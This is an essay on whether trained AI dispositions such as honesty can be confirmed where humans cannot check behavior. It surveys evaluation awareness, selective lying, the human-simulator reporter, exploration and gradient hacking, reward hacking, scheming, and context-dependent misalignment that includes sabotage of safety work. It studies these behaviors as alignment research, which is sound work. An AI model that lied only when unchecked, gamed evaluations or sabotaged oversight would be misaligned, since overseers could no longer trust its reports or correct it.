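# Confirming that trained AI dispositions hold where humans cannot evaluate behavior

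## What has to be confirmed, and why can it not be checked directly?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Much of it relies on grading, in which a person or another program scores a model's outputs and training strengthens whatever scored well. A different approach tries to shape the motivations behind the outputs, so that the model also acts well in cases nobody has graded. This approach looks more attractive as models take on work that people struggle to follow. But its success is hard to confirm, because developers can judge a model's conduct only in some situations, and they want good motivations mainly for situations where they can't.

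Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has publicly adopted a version of this approach. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, contrasts clear rules with cultivated judgment and aims for behavior that is safe and beneficial "across all circumstances". A company spokesperson said that models must be able to generalize broad principles to use good judgment in new situations (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic also lists honesty among the properties it wants. These statements of intent do not show whether training achieved what Anthropic wants.

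Suppose a developer has trained a model to be honest, and it has truthfully answered 1,000 test questions whose answers the testers could verify. Engineers now show it a design too complex for any human to follow and ask whether the design is safe. The model answers yes. The engineers cannot check this answer, so they would have to rely on the model's honesty, and their evidence for that honesty comes from questions whose answers humans could check.

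### What a disposition is

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way, including in untested situations. Philosophers usually describe one by a stimulus and a manifestation. The simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is that an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about. A glass is fragile because it would shatter if someone struck it, even if nobody ever does. Similarly, a model is honest if it would report its actual assessment, including its doubts, whenever someone asked.

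A model can produce good outputs without having a good disposition, as philosophers' counterexamples to the simple analysis of dispositions help show. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but an observer will see it break on every trial if a man who hates the sound of styrofoam tears it up whenever someone strikes it. Likewise, a model with no general tendency to honesty could give truthful answers because testers would catch and penalize any lie. Conversely, a fragile glass in good packing material survives every blow. David Lewis also described "finkish" dispositions, which "would straight away vanish if put to the test" (quoted in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*). A model with evaluation awareness, which recognizes that it is probably being tested, could show something similar.

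AI researchers often use "propensity" for much the same idea. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, distinguish it from capability, since a model may be able to instruct someone in building a bioweapon and still refrain. Similarly, an honest model can be wrong about the design, so even with perfect evidence of its honesty, the engineers would also need evidence of its competence.

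There have been attempts to measure propensities directly. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, treat a propensity as a hidden quantity θ. Each test item has a band, from b_l to b_u, within which a model is likely to succeed:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1; a sets how sharply success falls at the edges of the band; and A scales the peak to 1. More of a capability is always better, but too much of a propensity can hurt as well as too little. One of the study's four propensities, the tendency to make claims about things one does not know, bears on the engineers' question. A model with far too little of this tendency would never judge the design, and a model with too much would judge it even without the necessary knowledge.

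The researchers pushed six families of models toward either end of each scale, and the values of θ they estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on held-out tasks. This supports the idea that a tendency can be more than a summary of past outputs. The support is limited because the researchers had induced the tendencies themselves and could score all the tasks. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) cites the EU's AI Code of Practice among the sources that suggest using propensities to explain and predict what AI systems do.

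### Why shaping a disposition does not confirm it

According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, no existing method imparts particular values with high reliability. A developer who has trained a model for honesty therefore can't assume that it is honest, and someone has to measure what values it ended up with.

Training constrains behavior only on the inputs it uses, and more than one disposition can fit those inputs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) illustrates this with the invented word "saferous," which describes an answer that is safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. If E holds throughout training but not at deployment, a developer who trained on safe answers also trained on saferous ones, and cannot tell from the training record which disposition the model learned.

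By itself, this is a point of logic and does not make the two outcomes equally likely. Most conditions that could replace E are too contrived to expect a model to learn them. But some are not, such as "a person can check this answer". That condition determines which answers earn reward, so training bears on it directly. At least three rules would have produced the same 1,000 truthful answers: report your best assessment, say what a competent checker would accept, or tell the truth wherever a lie would be discovered. For the design, there is no competent checker and a lie would not be discovered, so the three rules may each give a different answer.

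Grading errors make the less desirable rules more likely. In a September 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a coding model that tampers with the tests that score its work. The scoring doesn't detect the tampering, so training reinforces it. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the scoring instead of doing what the developer intended.

A visible improvement in behavior also doesn't show what the model learned. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines a change in training after which researchers find fewer cases of deception. The model may have become less deceptive, or it may have become better at deceiving, or better at working out when it would get caught and honest only then. Karnofsky notes that this last result could still be useful if auditing were common enough that the model usually expected to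 be caught.

### Three ways a situation can be uncheckable

A situation is checkable if people can stage it safely and tell whether the model behaved well. Situations are uncheckable for different reasons, and the reason affects what might help.

The engineers' problem is that nobody can evaluate the model's answer, although anyone can give it the design today without risk. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith mentions an AI that takes many complicated actions in a field people understand poorly. He also mentions a simpler case, in which people want to know whether an AI is being honest but cannot tell. Other AI systems can help people judge, an approach researchers call scalable oversight. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question how far this approach can go, and asks whether a giant team of average crowdworkers could evaluate string theory research.

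In other situations, a model's behavior would be easy to judge, but the situation would be dangerous to stage. Anyone could see whether a model takes a real opportunity to seize power, but only if it is given one. Karnofsky compares this to King Lear, who had to decide how much power to give his daughters based on how they behaved while he still held it. He also cites the Volkswagen engines that ran clean only during laboratory emissions tests. Regulators could test those cars on the road, but no one should run the equivalent test on an AI that might disempower people. Carlsmith adds that more situations become dangerous to stage as AI systems become more capable. Even an ordinary conversation may be unsafe if the system is good enough at manipulation.

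The remaining obstacle is that the situation does not exist yet. No one can observe how a model would act in a world where cancer had been cured, or if it were much more intelligent. Carlsmith includes situations that are too scarce, such as tasks that take many months, which developers can run a few times but not as often as training needs. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes the same difficulty in engineering terms: listing every hazard before operation begins, as a traditional safety argument does, is infeasible for AI systems because new capabilities and risks emerge only through deployment-like testing.

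Better evaluators would help the engineers but not in the power-seizing case, where the difficulty is not in judging the behavior. A question can also move from the class that people cannot judge to the class that they cannot safely test. The engineers could answer theirs by building the design and running it, but if an unsafe design would kill people, they must not run that test.

### Generalization without room for mistakes

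Carlsmith calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI an option for catastrophic rogue behavior with a real chance of success, and safe if it does not. Developers can train and test on safe inputs as much as they like, but at some point the AI will meet a dangerous one. It has to decline the option the first time, because nobody can retrain it after a successful takeover. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes", where generalization means carrying behavior over from one set of inputs to another. The problem recurs with each more capable system, which faces new dangerous inputs.

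He does not think that this is enough to make the problem hopeless. He is confident that his friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had the chance, and engineers landed people on the moon at the first real attempt. Five further difficulties make the AI case worse, in his view:

- People may be unable to evaluate behavior accurately even on safe inputs.
- They may see bad behavior clearly and still fail to train it away. Carlsmith points to the trouble developers have in making current models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules.
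- They lack access to many inputs that would be safe to test if only they could obtain them.
- The AI may be working against them. Scheming is the covert, strategic pursuit of a hidden objective, and behaving well when watched is one way to do it.
- The AI's internal processing is opaque, which removes a check that would help with all the rest.

The comparison with Bob is limited because trust in a friend draws on a lifetime of dealing with other people and some introspective access to how human minds work. Bob also has reason to fear prison. Carlsmith replies that researchers can run far more experiments on an AI than on any human, across huge numbers of inputs, at computer speed and after each change to its training. He thinks it may not be hard to become more confident that an AI of roughly human ability would refuse power than that a human would. That seems plausible, but the volume of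 testing helps least with the difficulty he considers hardest, the adversarial one, because a competent schemer tries to behave exactly as a trustworthy system would.

He proposes four steps: getting the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, making sure it is not faking, learning enough about generalization to be justifiably confident about the dangerous inputs, and giving it instructions that rule out rogue behavior. He expects the last step to be comparatively easy. He also thinks some error at the start is tolerable, since a model accidentally rewarded for cheating during training will not necessarily attempt a takeover.

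A false verdict on one design is far less serious than the catastrophes Carlsmith writes about, but the problem has the same structure. The evidence comes from one set of situations and the decision concerns another. If people put a bad design into service based on the model's verdict, they may discover the error only when it causes damage.

### Which claim a deployment decision needs

"The model is honest" can mean any of three things, each stronger than the one before:

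- The record claim: it behaved well on the inputs that people tested.
- The deployment claim: it will behave well in the uncheckable situations that it will in fact meet.
- The universal claim: it holds the value everywhere, in every situation it could possibly face.

If the testers marked the 1,000 answers correctly, they have established the record claim. The engineers cannot act on that claim alone, because the questions did not cover their design.

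At the other extreme, the universal claim is close to the goal stated in Anthropic's constitution, and according to one influential argument, nothing much weaker would be enough. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025) reconstructs the argument this way: a superintelligent system whose values were even slightly off would optimize for them so hard that the result would be worthless to humans. The essay is partly a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a version of this case. Carlsmith accepts the argument for systems that pursue long-term outcomes without accepting correction, but he thinks nobody should build those. He argues that a system that follows instructions and rejects rogue options needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it actually encounters, just as an image classifier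 can be reliable enough to use even if some contrived picture would fool it. Carlsmith wrote that he was about to join Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, and he still calls it extremely dangerous to rely in this way on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives.

A deployment decision therefore needs the deployment claim. This claim is easier to support than the universal one, but not by as much as it sounds, because nobody has a list of the situations a model will encounter. Users will do unexpected things, and some users will be hostile. Developers can narrow the range of situations by restricting what the model may do and for whom, which makes the claim easier to support but the product less useful. They also have to decide how reliable the model must be. A system that advises on designs that could kill people needs to meet a higher standard than one that drafts letters.

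*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) names three conditions for inferring behavior in deployment from behavior in a test. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent the inputs in deployment, and success must extend beyond the particular items tested. Whether a thousand questions is enough depends on how rare a lie one needs to detect. The second condition necessarily fails, because the test included only questions that somebody could check. The engineers are trying to find out whether the third condition holds.

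The record still has some value, because the 1,000 answers rule out a model that lies often and carelessly. Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment tend to count bad behavior in unfamiliar situations as evidence but ignore good behavior there, and he is right that both should count.

### Where further evidence could come from

The 1,000 answers came from behavioral evaluations, which examine only what a model says and does. Such evaluations can reveal defects but cannot prove that none exist, a limit that *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) attributes to testing in general. Consistency tests vary the wording, the role or the stakes to see whether the honest behavior persists. Generalization studies train a model on one set of inputs and test it on another, which can stand in for uncheckable work if researchers withhold the answers. These methods are usually black-box,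 meaning they don't use the model's internal activations or weights.

White-box methods either read a model's internals or steer them, which means adding or suppressing a direction in the activations and observing how behavior changes. David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at the moment, from dispositional ones, which are typically inactive until something activates them. A reading taken on one input might therefore miss an attitude that only another input would activate.

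An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether a model has undesired objectives or tendencies. Researchers can test auditing methods on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a known flaw. Self-reports are a model's statements about its values, tendencies or past actions. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, at successive stages of training, and comparing these can show whether a disposition lasts as capability grows. A developer can combine evidence from several of these sources in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

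## How much can tests of behavior prove?

A behavioral evaluation can prove that a model has a fault, since one clear lie shows that it sometimes lies, but it can't prove that the model has none. Tests of capability have a similar limit. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that completing a task shows a model can do at least that much, while failing shows little. The paper cites a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better supporting tools, it exploited 71% of the overflows with a single attempt and all of them with several.

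Barnett and Thiergart discuss testing dispositions with honeypots, which are staged situations where a model could do harm, apparently without anyone noticing. Taking the bait reveals a bad tendency, but in their view declining it is not robust evidence of a good one, because the model may have recognized the test. Declining is still some evidence, since it counts against every kind of model that would have taken the bait. The strength of that evidence depends partly on statistics.

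### What a clean record bounds

Suppose a model lies at some fixed rate p on questions of a certain kind, and testers draw n questions of that kind independently. The chance that they see no lies at all is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, they look for the p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n.

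The 1,000 truthful answers in the engineers' example therefore put the model's rate of lying below about 0.3%, which still allows 300 lies in 100,000 answers. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million answers, all of them truthful. If a person takes one minute to check each answer, checking them all would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the questions are independent and that the testers recognize every lie. If 1,000 questions are built from 50 templates, they may carry little more information than 50 independent questions, for which the bound is about 6%. If the testers recognize only a fraction d of the lies, the bound becomes 3/(dn), so missing half the lies doubles it. Nobody could recognize a lie about the engineers' design, so d is zero for questions of that kind, and the testers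 get no bound however many they ask.

The bound covers only the distribution that the testers sampled, so it doesn't carry over from questions that people could check to questions they couldn't. If a share f of the questions in deployment comes from outside that distribution, the worst-case rate of lying after n clean tests is about 3/n + f. If one question in every hundred is uncheckable, the worst case after three million clean tests is still slightly over 1%, and more tests of the same sort cannot bring it below 1%.

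Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, simulated how much failure rates can differ between testing and deployment. An agent has to cross a grid that contains deadly lava. Visible guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One simulated agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. Another follows the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. With eight failures in 100,000 episodes, we can correctly conclude at 95% confidence that the second agent's failure rate on the test layouts is below about 0.014%. In deployment, the first agent failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. Because Santos-Grueiro specified both agents in advance, these figures illustrate a mechanism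 but don't show how often training produces agents like the second.

### When two hypotheses pass the same tests

The grid is an instance of what statisticians call an identification problem, which asks whether an observer can work back from data to the one thing that produced it. Santos-Grueiro sets up the general case with these definitions:

- An interaction history h is a sequence of inputs and responses, and H is the set of all possible histories.
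- A hypothesis θ specifies how the model would behave across all of H. "Honest everywhere" and "honest where a person can check" are different hypotheses.
- A test regime E is a finite protocol, under which testers observe behavior only on a limited set of histories, H_E.
- A signal z is any information available to the model that correlates with the test regime, such as the formatting of a prompt.
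- Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are behaviorally equivalent under E if they give the same probability to every dataset D that the testers could collect: P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D).
- A hypothesis is verifiable under E if no other hypothesis is behaviorally equivalent to it.

Santos-Grueiro calls a model evaluation-aware if its behavior depends on z. A model can meet this definition without recognizing a test, for example if it has come to rely on the usual layout of test prompts.

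The theorem assumes that testers observe behavior only on a finite set of histories, that behavior depends on z under some of the possible hypotheses, and that at least two hypotheses agree on all of H_E but differ somewhere outside it. Under these assumptions, no behavioral test that stays within E can tell those two hypotheses apart.

The proof writes out the probability of observing any history of length t:

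P_θ(h) = ∫ P(z | E) · ∏ P(o_i | h_{i−1}) · π_θ(a_i | h_{i−1}, o_i, z) dz

Here o_i is the testers' i-th input, a_i is the model's response, h_{i−1} is the history up to that point, and π_θ is the probability of a response under hypothesis θ. The product runs over the t steps. The first two factors depend on the test and not on the model. The third is the same for both hypotheses, because they agree throughout H_E. Every history therefore has the same probability under both, and so does every dataset. No rule can tell them apart better than chance, however much data testers collect within the same regime.

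Santos-Grueiro presents this as a conditional result, and it depends almost entirely on the third assumption. If two hypotheses agree on everything that testers observe and differ elsewhere, the conclusion follows immediately, even without the signal z. The signal makes such a case more plausible, because it would be less strange for training to produce a model that responds to a single cue separating tests from deployment than one that misbehaves on a random scatter of untested inputs. Santos-Grueiro also built a small language model that behaves compliantly when an explicit test cue is present and differently when it is absent. This shows that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training tends to produce them.

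The paper also bounds how far behavior in the two regimes can diverge. Let R be the regime, either test or deployment with equal probability, and let Z be everything the model can observe. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much those observations reveal about the regime. Then

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

where V, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two regimes give to any set of actions. If nothing about the regime leaks through, behavior cannot differ between the two. This gives testers a reason to make tests resemble deployment, and researchers have measured how often current models notice the difference. As a guarantee, though, the bound is very demanding. Capping V at one in a million requires I(Z; R) to be no more than 5 × 10⁻¹³ nats (a bit is about 0.69 nats).

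Disguising the tests also does little to help the engineers. Their design differs from the test questions in content, and better formatting cannot hide that difference because the model has to read the content to answer. The testers would need questions that look just as impossible to check but whose answers they secretly know.

"Verifiable" is a stricter standard here than the deployment claim requires. If two hypotheses differ only in how the model would punctuate a poem, a developer can ignore the difference. The theorem becomes a practical problem when one of the remaining plausible hypotheses predicts bad behavior.

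### An honest reporter and a simulator of human belief

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a bad hypothesis that is hard to dismiss as contrived. An AI system runs a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any given sequence of actions. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and some would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the picture looks fine although the diamond is gone. If the predictor forecasts that misleading picture correctly, it must in some sense contain information about the tampering. The developers therefore train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's computation.

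They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer. Two quite different reporters would do perfectly on those cases:

- The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor's computation represents the diamond as gone, the answer is that it has gone.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

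The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers wherever people can tell what happened, so they have the same loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. Their answers differ when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the developers need the reporter. Labeling mistakes would favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them, while training penalizes the direct translator for answering correctly.

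Better training data helps up to a point. A trusted person could operate the vault, tamper with it in ways that fool other people, and supply the true answers. This would rule out a reporter that simulates the onlookers, but not one that makes the best possible inference using human concepts, since that reporter would detect any trick a human operator could think up. Developers could then use AI assistants to improve the operator's understanding, but a reporter could match that too. It would still disagree with the direct translator whenever the vault's AI exploited something that even people with assistants had not grasped. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data is not sufficient in the worst case, and that something in the training process must favor the direct translator over reporters that do equally well.

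It is hard to say what that something would be. A preference for simple or fast reporters helps only if the honest one is simpler or faster, and it may not be. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, on the idea that a simulator of human belief would ignore much of that state. A dishonest reporter can get around this by using the internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the possible worlds that fit what people can see. If simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating honestly, this trick is also simpler and faster than honest translation.

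These arguments come from a deliberately pessimistic method. Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely that case is. They show that developers cannot tell from a reporter's success on the easy questions it was trained on whether it will also answer hard ones honestly, though they say it seems plausible at first sight that it would. Experiments on how honesty generalizes provide evidence about how likely this is.

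The two reporters correspond to two of the rules that fit the engineers' 1,000 answers. If the design has a flaw that no reviewer would find, only a model that reports its own assessment will mention it.

### Preferences remain open even if behavior is fully known

All of these difficulties arise because some behavior goes unobserved. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even testers who could see everything a model would ever do could not deduce its preferences from that behavior.

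Their setup describes an agent by a reward function R, which assigns values to actions in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule for what to do in each state. Observers can see at most the policy, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with it if p(R) = π. Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and output π regardless. Always telling the truth is therefore compatible with valuing truth and pursuing it competently, valuing deception and being perfectly incompetent at it, or having no preferences at all.

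Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Reversing both the planner and the reward function, to give (−p, −R), leaves the behavior unchanged and makes the description hardly any longer. Some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. One assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward. The explanation people would find reasonable, with its particular mixture of values and biases, is probably more complicated, though this is a conjecture. The results about simplicity also assume a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely.

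The title's restriction to irrational agents matters. If observers could assume that an agent plans optimally, they could remove much of the ambiguity by watching it in enough different environments. They cannot assume this about a language model or a person.

The result matters less for a deployment decision than it first appears to. A developer who knew everything a model would do would know its dispositions, and would not have to settle what it wanted. But nobody knows that much, so in practice people infer a preference from observed behavior ("it values honesty") and then use that preference to predict behavior they have not observed. Inferring the preference requires an assumption about how the model turns preferences into actions, which the behavior itself does not provide. The assumption also matters if the model later becomes more capable, because a model that wants to deceive but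 plans badly could act like an honest one until its planning improves.

### What each kind of evaluation assumes

Evaluators can question a finished model as it is, or they can train it on the task first (fine-tuning), which changes what they have to assume. Evan Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) sorts evaluations into four classes, each with its own key assumption. He uses "alignment evaluation" to mean a test of propensity rather than capability.

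| Class of evaluation | What evaluators do | Key assumption | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral, no fine-tuning | Test the model as it is | The model does not game the evaluation | Capability or alignment |
| Behavioral, with reinforcement learning | Reward success on the task, then test | No exploration hacking | Capability |
| Behavioral, with matched examples | Train on examples from the same pool as the test items, then test | No gradient hacking | Capability |
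| Understanding-based | Assess how well people understand the model's workings | "???" | Alignment, if anyone can make it work |

A model games an evaluation when it chooses answers to mislead the evaluators. In the first class, no training takes place during the test, so nothing corrects a model that does this. Hubinger argues that a sufficiently cautious model would be very hard to trick, because some evidence is easier to verify than to produce. In an example he takes from Paul Christiano, a model treats every situation as a test until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has factored it. Today's testers cannot supply the factors, but the model could verify them by multiplying.

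A model that cautious would also behave well through much of its deployment, so the example raises more concern about a single catastrophic act than about everyday dishonesty. But a model that lies only when nobody can check its answer has to judge only whether anyone could check, rather than whether it is being tested or deployed. It can often judge this from the question itself.

Fine-tuning makes it harder for a model to hide a capability, because training should remove a deliberate failure. However, reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. In exploration hacking, the model deliberately avoids the successful behavior, so training has nothing to strengthen. Evaluators can respond by first training the model on human demonstrations, if people can provide them.

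A model trained on matched examples doesn't explore, so to defeat the evaluation it would need gradient hacking, which means thinking in ways that influence how training changes it. Hubinger expects this to be so difficult that these evaluations will probably stay trustworthy until models are well beyond human ability. He makes exceptions for some designs, such as those that let a model edit its own weights.

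This more reliable kind of evaluation mostly measures what a model can do. If developers train a model to tell the truth on some task and it then does so, they have learned that it can tell the truth there, but not whether it would have done so without that training. Among the behavioral classes, the first is therefore the main way to measure dispositions, but it is also the one Hubinger trusts least for advanced systems. To rely on it, evaluators need grounds for believing that the model is not gaming them, and more evaluations of the same class cannot provide those grounds.

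### Why people trust a friend they have never tested

Someone could object that if we should distrust whatever our evidence fails to settle, we should distrust everything. A bridge that has carried every truck so far could still collapse next Tuesday. Carlsmith trusts his friend Bob not to kill him, but "Bob would never kill me" and "Bob would kill me if he were certain to get away with it" predict the same years of friendship. All inductive reasoning goes beyond its data, yet people are right to cross bridges and trust their friends.

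The objection correctly shows that underdetermination alone is no argument against trusting a model. But it also makes the conclusion depend on what people believed before they looked at the record. In an example with invented numbers, testers start out 50% confident that a model is honest. They give a 40% chance that it is a careless liar, which lies in one answer out of a hundred, and a 10% chance that it is a selective liar, which lies only when nobody can check. A careless liar would give 1,000 truthful answers in a row only about four times in 100,000, so a test with that result almost rules it out. The probability that the model is honest rises to 83%, and the probability that it is a selective liar rises to 17%. Honesty is still five times as likely as selective lying, just as it was before the test.

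Several things could justify that five-to-one ratio in Bob's case. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers too, yet they observe that people often agree about one another's preferences and irrationality. They infer that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. One might be that other people want recognizably human things and pursue them with moderate competence.

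Experience also supports this trust. Many people have had the chance to kill a friend, and very few have done it. Bob has much the same biology and upbringing as those people, so their conduct is evidence about his. Deception also takes people effort, and someone who faked a friendship for twenty years would probably slip. But this trust has limits, because few people have seen what a friend does when offered absolute power, and the record of dictators suggests that some would turn on their friends.

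Much less of this applies to AI. Developers have useful experience with earlier models, including cases where the truth came out after the model had answered. But each new model is trained differently, and cases where the truth never came out add nothing to that experience. There is also no reason to think that faking is hard for a model in the way it is for Bob. Behaving differently when nobody can check might require only one learned condition. Simplicity could favor either the honest rule or the human simulator, since the honest rule is shorter to state in words but the human simulator may be easier to compute.

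Selective lying is also a more serious possibility than an arbitrary pattern of failure, because training rewards whatever satisfies a checker, including lies that go undetected. Parents and teachers, too, can reward only the honesty they see, yet many people turn out honest. That is mildly reassuring, although children may have social instincts that a model lacks.

Priors based on people may not be needed. Carlsmith suggests that good generalization in current systems may already come from "a complex tangle of strange alien drives", and that similar tangles could work as well in more powerful systems. His comparison with image classifiers supports the claim that a system need not be human-like to be dependable. But people learned that those classifiers were dependable by checking the labels against the pictures, and they cannot check the engineers' design in this way.

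Engineers trust a bridge under loads it has never carried because they know from a theory of materials which differences between loads matter. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith hopes for something similar from a behavioral science of AI. This science would use the large number of experiments that AI permits to find regularities that predict a model's behavior. He notes that concepts such as integrity and narcissism plausibly grew out of far less systematic observation of people.

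Such a science could eventually provide evidence for or against the five-to-one ratio. Researchers would have to predict, for many models and training methods, which ones will lie on questions that appear uncheckable but whose answers the testers know. If the predictions kept coming true, developers would have evidence about how often a given kind of training produces a model that lies selectively. The value of that evidence to the engineers would depend on how closely the test questions resemble ones that nobody can answer.

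## Does consistent behavior across contexts show a stable disposition?

So far the engineers' evidence comes from one kind of test, a list of questions with known answers. Suppose the testers also watch the model summarize medical studies, report on its own coding work and negotiate for a user, and find it honest every time. They would become more confident that the model is honest, because a trait that appears in many unrelated contexts is more likely to come from the model than from any one test.

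A rough calculation shows that consistent behavior across contexts can be strong evidence of a stable disposition. Suppose a model with no general tendency toward honesty has an even chance of being honest in each context, for reasons specific to that context. It would have a (1/2)^10 chance, or about one in a thousand, of being honest in all of ten contexts. A generally honest model would almost certainly be honest in all ten, so ten honest results favor general honesty by about a thousand to one.

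Consistent behavior across contexts can show a stable disposition only if the contexts differ in the features on which rival explanations depend. For example, if people can check a model's claims in all of ten contexts, a model that lies only when people can't check would do as well as an honest one, and testing ninety more such contexts wouldn't help.

### Do alignment tests measure a common tendency?

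If good behavior comes from broad tendencies, models that do well on one alignment test should also tend to do well on others. To check this, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) compared the scores of 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 tests of such things as deception, reward hacking, factual accuracy and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

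The researchers calculated a Spearman correlation for each pair of tests, which compares how the two tests rank the models. It is 1 if the rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They also calculated the first principal component, the single weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation among the models, and used the other tests to predict how the models would rank on a left-out test. To see what chance alone would produce, they shuffled each test's scores among the models 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results.

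Capable models may score well on some alignment tests simply because they know more. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis after removing the part of each score that performance in science, mathematics and coding could predict.

| Measure | Original scores | Capability removed | Chance range, original scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation between tests | 0.107 | 0.063 | −0.019 to 0.029 |
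| Variance captured by first component | 28.2% | 28.8% | 15.3% to 20.8% |
| Correlation of predicted and actual rankings on a left-out test | 0.288 | 0.165 | −0.098 to 0.097 |

All of these results lie outside the chance range, so the tests share something, but not much. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.107 means that a model that scores higher than another on one test has about a 54% chance of scoring higher on the other test, compared with 50% for unrelated tests. The first component explains less than 30% of the variation.

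The correlations also vary widely between pairs of tests, which the average does not show. Two tests of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, did not correlate strongly, so even reward hacking may not be a single tendency. However, OpenAI's combined test of beneficial traits had a correlation of 0.85 with an internal test of factual accuracy and 0.84 with DeceptionBench. I think this better supports a narrower tendency related to truthfulness than a general tendency to be aligned.

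Even a strong common factor would not show that any particular model has a stable disposition, because such correlations describe differences between models. If all 13 were equally honest, their honesty would produce no correlation. A shared factor could also arise because OpenAI's training improved over time, or because some models refuse requests more readily and many of the tests reward refusal. Jagadeesh and colleagues caution that their results apply to this small set of models from one company. Training experiments, which their paper also includes, can show more directly whether good behavior spreads.

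A further limit for the engineers is that all 33 tests produced a score, so the common factor reflects only behavior that someone or something could judge.

### Well behaved in chats, misaligned in agentic tasks

A model can behave well on average and still behave badly in a particular context. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described such a case in 2025. They taught a model facts about reward hacks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks whose scoring it could exploit. According to a summary by Jagadeesh and colleagues, the model learned to exploit the scoring and, at about the same point in training, began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

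MacDiarmid's team then applied a standard kind of safety training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, using chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task through a series of actions. For example, a model that had misbehaved in ten runs out of a hundred might still do so in up to seven. MacDiarmid's team called the result context-dependent misalignment.

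Someone who tested this model only in chats could have tried hundreds of topics and found it consistently well behaved. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give general reasons to expect models to behave differently as agents. A model answering a question about a hypothetical scenario gets a short description and usually picks from a few options, while an agent has to infer what matters from emails, files and chat messages, and its outputs become actions. They concede that their case is preliminary and that the question is empirical.

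Dubiński and colleagues produced similar gaps in experiments. They started from an earlier finding that a model trained to write insecure code without telling the user may also give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. Developers might hope to prevent this by mixing in good examples, so the researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two older OpenAI models, on various mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each question. They asked the questions both normally and with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the coding examples.

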